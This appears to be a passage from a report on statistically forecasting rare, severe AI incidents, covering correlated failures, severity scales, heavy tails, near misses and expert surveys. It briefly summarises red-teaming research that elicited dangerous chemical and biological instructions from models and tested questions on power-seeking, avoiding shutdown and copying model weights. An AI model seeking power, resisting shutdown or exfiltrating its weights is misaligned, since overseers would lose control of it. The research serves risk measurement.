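A risk that is negligible in each cell can be large across the whole grid. Suppose each of the 320 cells has a 0.2% chance of a severe failure in a year. Anyone responsible for a single cell would expect one about every 500 years. If the cells are independent, the chance of at least one severe failure somewhere is

1 − 0.998³²⁰ = 47%

But the cells aren't independent if they use the same models. Each of the eight model families appears in 40 cells, so a fault in one family could cause failures in ten sectors at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The table compares three cases in which every cell has a 0.2% risk.

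| Source of the risk | Expected failures a year | Chance of at least one | Chance of 40 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults in each cell | 0.64 | 47% | Practically zero |
| 90% independent faults, 10% faults that hit a whole family | 0.64 | 44% | 0.16% |
| Only faults that hit a whole family | 0.64 | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Shared faults make a year without failures more likely and a disastrous year far more likely. The expected number of failures doesn't change, so a forecast of the average is the same in all three cases. A simulation can show the difference if it draws family-wide faults separately and applies each one to all 40 cells.

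Common-cause failures are a serious problem for insurers, who rely on most customers not claiming at the same time. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) discusses a failure in a model that many insured companies depend on. All of them could have grounds to claim at once, and no buyer would plausibly pay a premium large enough to cover the worst case.

*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) describes two other shared shocks: an update that makes a model worse for all its users, and an attack that spreads through connected software tools. Insurers have mature methods, such as copulas, for modelling losses that occur together, but they lack a history of AI catastrophes to estimate how strongly losses cluster. The paper suggests using cloud outages and faulty software updates as substitutes, though these may spread differently from a fault in a model's behaviour.

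### What zero events prove

A clean record puts an upper limit on a risk, and the limit is often high. If each trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit known as the rule of three:

upper limit ≈ 3 / n

A developer that runs 3,000 tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. At a billion queries a day, a rate just under that limit would produce almost a million failures daily. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

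The same rule works for years. Five years without a severe failure anywhere in the grid are compatible with a rate of up to 3 / 5 = 0.6 a year. At 0.6 a year, the chance of at least one severe failure next year would be 45%. Spread over 320 cells, that rate is about 0.19% per cell a year. This is almost the same risk as in the previous example, although the small figure sounds reassuring.

The limit applies only to failures that someone would have recorded. If only half of severe failures reach the database, the limit on the real rate doubles to 1.2 a year. The limit is also valid only if the trials are varied and resemble future use. The absence of recorded severe failures in an older model may be weak evidence about its replacement.

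### Severity scales

To separate severe incidents from the rest, someone has to rate them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of its 13 types of harm. MIT FutureTech, a research group, gave a panel of experts a ten-category version of the scale and published its detailed thresholds. Three of those categories appear here.

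| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Less than $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2. Minor | Moderate or severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
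| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting more than 1 million people |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance or global loss of privacy |

The $25.6 million scam would be at level 3. So would a driverless car killing a pedestrian, although EU law counts any death as a serious incident. The levels are very wide. Level 4, for example, includes both an accident with 200 deaths and one with 900,000. A financial loss of $50 billion fits no level, because it is too large for level 4 and too small for level 5.

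Averaging the levels makes little sense. One catastrophic incident and one negligible incident average 3, the same as two substantial ones, but the first pair could involve more than a million deaths and the second pair as few as two. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analyses the tracker's data, therefore treats the ratings only as a ranking, in which level 4 is worse than level 3 by an unspecified amount.

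The scale also rates each incident on its own, so it misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. A thousand small privacy violations would all get the lowest ratings, even if together they did more damage than one large breach.

### How many incidents are severe

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* uses a version of the tracker's data with 1,498 incidents. The largest category is malicious use, with 567, and the smallest is socioeconomic and environmental harm, with 24. Each incident has separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred severity for each of ten types of harm, 30 in all. An analyst who counts only direct harm will generally find fewer severe incidents than one who also counts inferred harm, so forecasters have to state which ratings they use.

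Severity varies greatly by type of harm. Only one incident has a rating above negligible for direct environmental damage, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. From 2023 to 2024, incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories almost doubled, and those with a high national security impact rose from 10 to 29.

A rise from 10 to 29 high-impact incidents is too large to be chance alone, but part of it reflects the growth of the database. The hackathon team's totals for the same two years were 149 and 215, so the high-impact share rose from about 7% to 13%. With so few high-impact incidents, the evidence for a rise in their share is much weaker than for a rise in their number.

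Regulatory labels are a poor substitute for severity ratings. The MIT AI Incident Tracker puts 5% of incidents in the "unacceptable" tier of the EU AI Act and 26% in the "high risk" tier. These tiers depend on what a system is for, so an incident involving a death can fall in a lower tier than a harmless error.

*CSETv0*, an older set of human labels from the AI Incident Database, lists 46 of its 99 incidents as negligible, 19 as minor, 12 as moderate, 6 as severe and 16 as unclear. The severe share is therefore 6% if none of the unclear incidents was severe and 22% if all of them were. This range is rough because the sample is small, and the share may be quite different now because the labels predate the current boom in deepfakes.

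When a category is small, incidents wrongly added to it can outnumber the real ones. If 15 of 1,500 incidents are truly severe, a model that finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the others will flag about 43, of which about 30 aren't severe. MIT warns that language models also tend to use only a narrow part of a rating scale, which could push the ratings of extreme incidents towards the middle. People should therefore read every incident rated near or above the severe threshold, which is manageable because there are so few.

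### Forecasting frequency and severity

If severity labels are reliable, a forecaster can split the total into two series, severe incidents and all others. This requires giving each incident one overall severity level, usually its highest rating on any type of harm.

When each forecast's variance is set equal to the forecast itself, reconciliation has almost no effect on the severe series. For example, if the forecasts are 0.5 severe incidents, 399.5 others and a total of 420, reconciliation raises the severe forecast from 0.5 to 0.512. Errors in the total therefore have little effect on the severe forecast, but the total's data can't improve it much either.

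A frequency-severity model forecasts how many incidents will happen and how much damage each will do, then combines the two:

expected loss = expected number of incidents × average loss per incident

Suppose each of the 399.5 expected ordinary incidents costs $10,000 and a severe one costs $1 billion. The expected loss is about $4 million from ordinary incidents and $500 million from severe ones. Severe incidents are about one in 800 of the total but account for 99% of the expected loss. If they become twice as common, the expected loss almost doubles, to about $1 billion, while the expected number of incidents rises by only 0.5.

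The expected loss is still a poor guide to a typical year. In 61% of years, no severe incident would occur, and the loss would be about $4 million. An insurer needs the full distribution to decide how much money to hold in reserve.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the largest possible losses are rising. If the rate halved and the average loss tripled, the expected loss would rise by 50%. The paper warns that if losses are extreme enough, selling more policies may not spread the risk, because each policy adds more exposure to catastrophe than its premium can cover.

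#### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if very large events are rare but much more common than a normal or exponential distribution would predict. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with such events. A standard method chooses a high threshold, u, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the losses above it:

P(loss > u + y, given loss > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

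Here σ sets the scale, and ξ determines how heavy the tail is. If the threshold and σ are both $1 million, a loss above the threshold has practically no chance of exceeding $101 million when ξ is close to 0, a 0.04% chance when ξ is 0.5 and a 1% chance when ξ is 1. At ξ = 1 or more, the expected loss is infinite, so the average of past losses never converges, however many losses are recorded.

Estimating ξ precisely requires many large events. If the true ξ is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.05 with 1,000 large events and about 0.6 with six. The older labels include only six severe incidents, which is too few to tell whether ξ is closer to 0 or 1, even if each incident had an exact dollar value.

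*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) suggests borrowing data from similar systems. For a warehouse robot that uses AI, the model starts with data from conventional robots, then adds a small probability, ε, of a failure whose severity follows a generalised Pareto distribution with shape parameter ξ. At first, the estimate of extreme risk depends almost entirely on the values chosen for ε and ξ. The user can revise them as incidents occur.

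Past losses may also be a poor guide to future ones if AI systems change abruptly. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) analyses how sudden jumps in a system's capabilities could produce heavy-tailed outcomes. A tail fitted to incidents before such a jump could greatly understate the risk after it.

### Large terrorist attacks

Terrorism has a much longer record of severe events, and deaths are a common unit of severity. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked how likely an attack as large as 9/11 had been, given the history of smaller ones. They used 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and defined a catastrophic attack as one that killed at least 2,749 people, the reported toll in New York. They removed 9/11 itself from the data, and the largest remaining attack had killed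 about 500 people.

Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a new sample of attacks from the record at random, allowing repeats.
2. Fit a tail model to the attacks in the sample that killed at least ten people.
3. Calculate the chance that at least one attack in a record of that length would be catastrophic.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and average the results.

The repeated samples show how much the estimate depends on the particular attacks in the record. Clauset and Woodard also used three tail models, because they couldn't tell from the data which was right. Under a power law, an attack ten times as large is about 25 times as rare. Each attack then has a 0.0027% chance of being catastrophic, so the expected number of catastrophes in 13,274 attacks is 0.36, and the chance of at least one is 30%.

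The forecasts for 2012 to 2021 assume three different numbers of deadly attacks a year.

| Tail model | Chance in 1968–2007 | 90% range | Forecast, 400 attacks a year | 2,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 20% to 41% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6% to 17% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

When the researchers also let the data determine where the tail begins, the power law's estimate rose to 35%, with a range of 18% to 67%. They concluded that 9/11 was not a statistical outlier. They got a similar result using only attacks from before 9/11. In tests on simulated data with a known true probability, the estimates were on average within a few percent of it for samples of about 100 events or more.

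The number of attacks affects the forecasts more than the choice of tail model. Changing the model alters the middle forecast by a factor of 2.4, while going from 400 to 10,000 attacks a year raises the power law's forecast eightfold. For AI, this suggests that a forecaster who can't determine the shape of the tail can still learn a lot from how quickly use is growing.

The method assumes that the process behind the attacks stays roughly the same, which Clauset and Woodard acknowledge is unlikely in the long term. This is even less plausible for AI, where a new model can replace an old one within months. AI incident databases also have far fewer severe events and usually lack an exact measure of harm.

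### Rare outputs from language models

Developers can generate their own data on rare failures by testing a model repeatedly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict failures among tens of thousands of queries from tests of a few hundred.

Researchers measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that gets a safe answer once may still produce a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts. Elicitation probabilities provide more information than the rule of three, which treats all safe answers the same and so can't show which queries were more likely to produce an unsafe one.

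Small probabilities add up over many queries:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one is 63%.

Jones and colleagues used extreme value theory to predict the most dangerous query in a larger set. They converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores. The line relates the score to the logarithm of the number of queries, so each tenfold increase in queries raises the predicted top score by the same amount.

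Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Extending the line gives about 0.2% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000. A small test can therefore help predict failures that did not occur during it.

The main experiment covered instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries intended to elicit these instructions. The researchers tested two Claude models and their base versions, which lacked safety training. For efficiency, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

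| Result | Extreme value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the riskiest query, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for how often high-risk queries occur, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Average error for the chance of any failure, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The extreme value method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the riskiest query's true probability in 72% of cases, and in 86% when it used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. But its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. These forecasts are useful for flagging a possible danger, but they aren't reliable as precise failure rates.

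In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. It also did well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying a model's weights elsewhere, though a model's answers to such questions may not match its actions.

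The tests and the larger sets contained the same kind of query. Jones and colleagues didn't test attackers who change their approach when one fails, as real attackers do. They also didn't check forecasts for billions of queries, because generating the data would have been too expensive. Forecasting incidents from these rates, as from other test rates, would also require estimating how often someone acts on a harmful response.

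### Near misses

Near misses are more common than disasters and can reveal a growing danger earlier. The simplest model is

severe incidents = near misses × share of near misses that become severe

Suppose there are 200 near misses a year and one severe incident for every 400, which gives 0.5 severe incidents a year. If near misses double to 400, the change is obvious within a year, but a doubling of severe incidents could take decades to confirm.

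The ratio of severe incidents to near misses is hard to estimate. If there are 200 near misses a year and one severe incident in two years, the 95% range for the ratio runs from about one in 16,000 to one in 72, which means 0.013 to 2.8 expected severe incidents a year. The ratio may also change. A better safeguard could turn many disasters into near misses, increasing the number of near misses even though the danger has fallen.

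Voluntary reporting adds another problem, because a campaign that encourages people to report near misses will increase the number of reports even if near misses are no more frequent. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), NASA says that data from its voluntary aviation reporting system can't be used to estimate total frequency or a stable trend. Such reports are still useful for learning how failures begin. To estimate a rate, a company would need to log near misses automatically and record how often it ran the AI system.

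To help forecast a disaster, precursors must also involve the same mechanism. Near misses with factory robots don't help estimate the risk of an AI-assisted cyberattack. A rule that requires reports only after confirmed harm can miss the most useful precursors, such as the theft of a dangerous model's weights.

### Expert judgement

Some disasters have never happened and have no measurable precursors, so estimates of their probability come mainly from expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Each expert divided 100 points among the five severity levels to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

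On average, the experts estimated that dangerous AI capabilities would have a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations took no additional measures against AI risks (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%). They put the chance for competitive races between developers or states at 16.6%. Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. With practical safeguards, only five stayed above 10%, but all 24 were above 5%.

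Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. The interval shows uncertainty about the panel's average, so the true probability could easily lie outside it. "Catastrophic" also covers harms as different as a $100 billion loss and a million deaths, so experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind.

The 24 probabilities can't simply be combined, because the risks overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Combining the probabilities as if the risks were separate and independent would turn a 5% chance for each into a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. To forecast the overall risk, a researcher would have to ask the experts directly about the chance of any catastrophe.

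### Using uncertain estimates

Critics object that estimates from so few events are too uncertain to use. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) gives the example of a forecaster in 1864 who relied only on history and predicted that no US president would be killed in office in the next 40 years, a period in which three were killed.

The example is a good argument against treating zero past events as zero risk, but a forecaster using the rule of three would have done better. By 1864, the United States had had presidents for 75 years without an assassination, so the upper limit was 3 / 75 = 0.04 assassinations a year, or 1.6 over 40 years. At that limit, the chance of three or more is about 22%, so the forecaster's wide range would have included the three that occurred.

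A wide range of estimates can still be enough to make a decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and halves the chance of a $1 billion loss. For a company that cares only about its average costs, the safeguard is worth buying if the annual chance of the loss is above 4%. If plausible models give estimates from 5% to 30%, the company should buy it even though the highest estimate is six times the lowest.

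*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) takes a similar approach to insuring AI agents, which have no systematic claims history. It tests whether its conclusions hold under explicit assumptions about losses, as insurers did in the early years of cyber and terrorism cover, and doesn't present the results as final prices.

A range of probabilities is less helpful when it includes the point at which the decision changes. If the chance of losing $1 billion is between 1% and 10%, the company can't tell from average costs whether the safeguard is worthwhile. The decision may then depend on whether the company could survive the loss. If the loss would bankrupt it, paying for the safeguard might be reasonable even at 1%.
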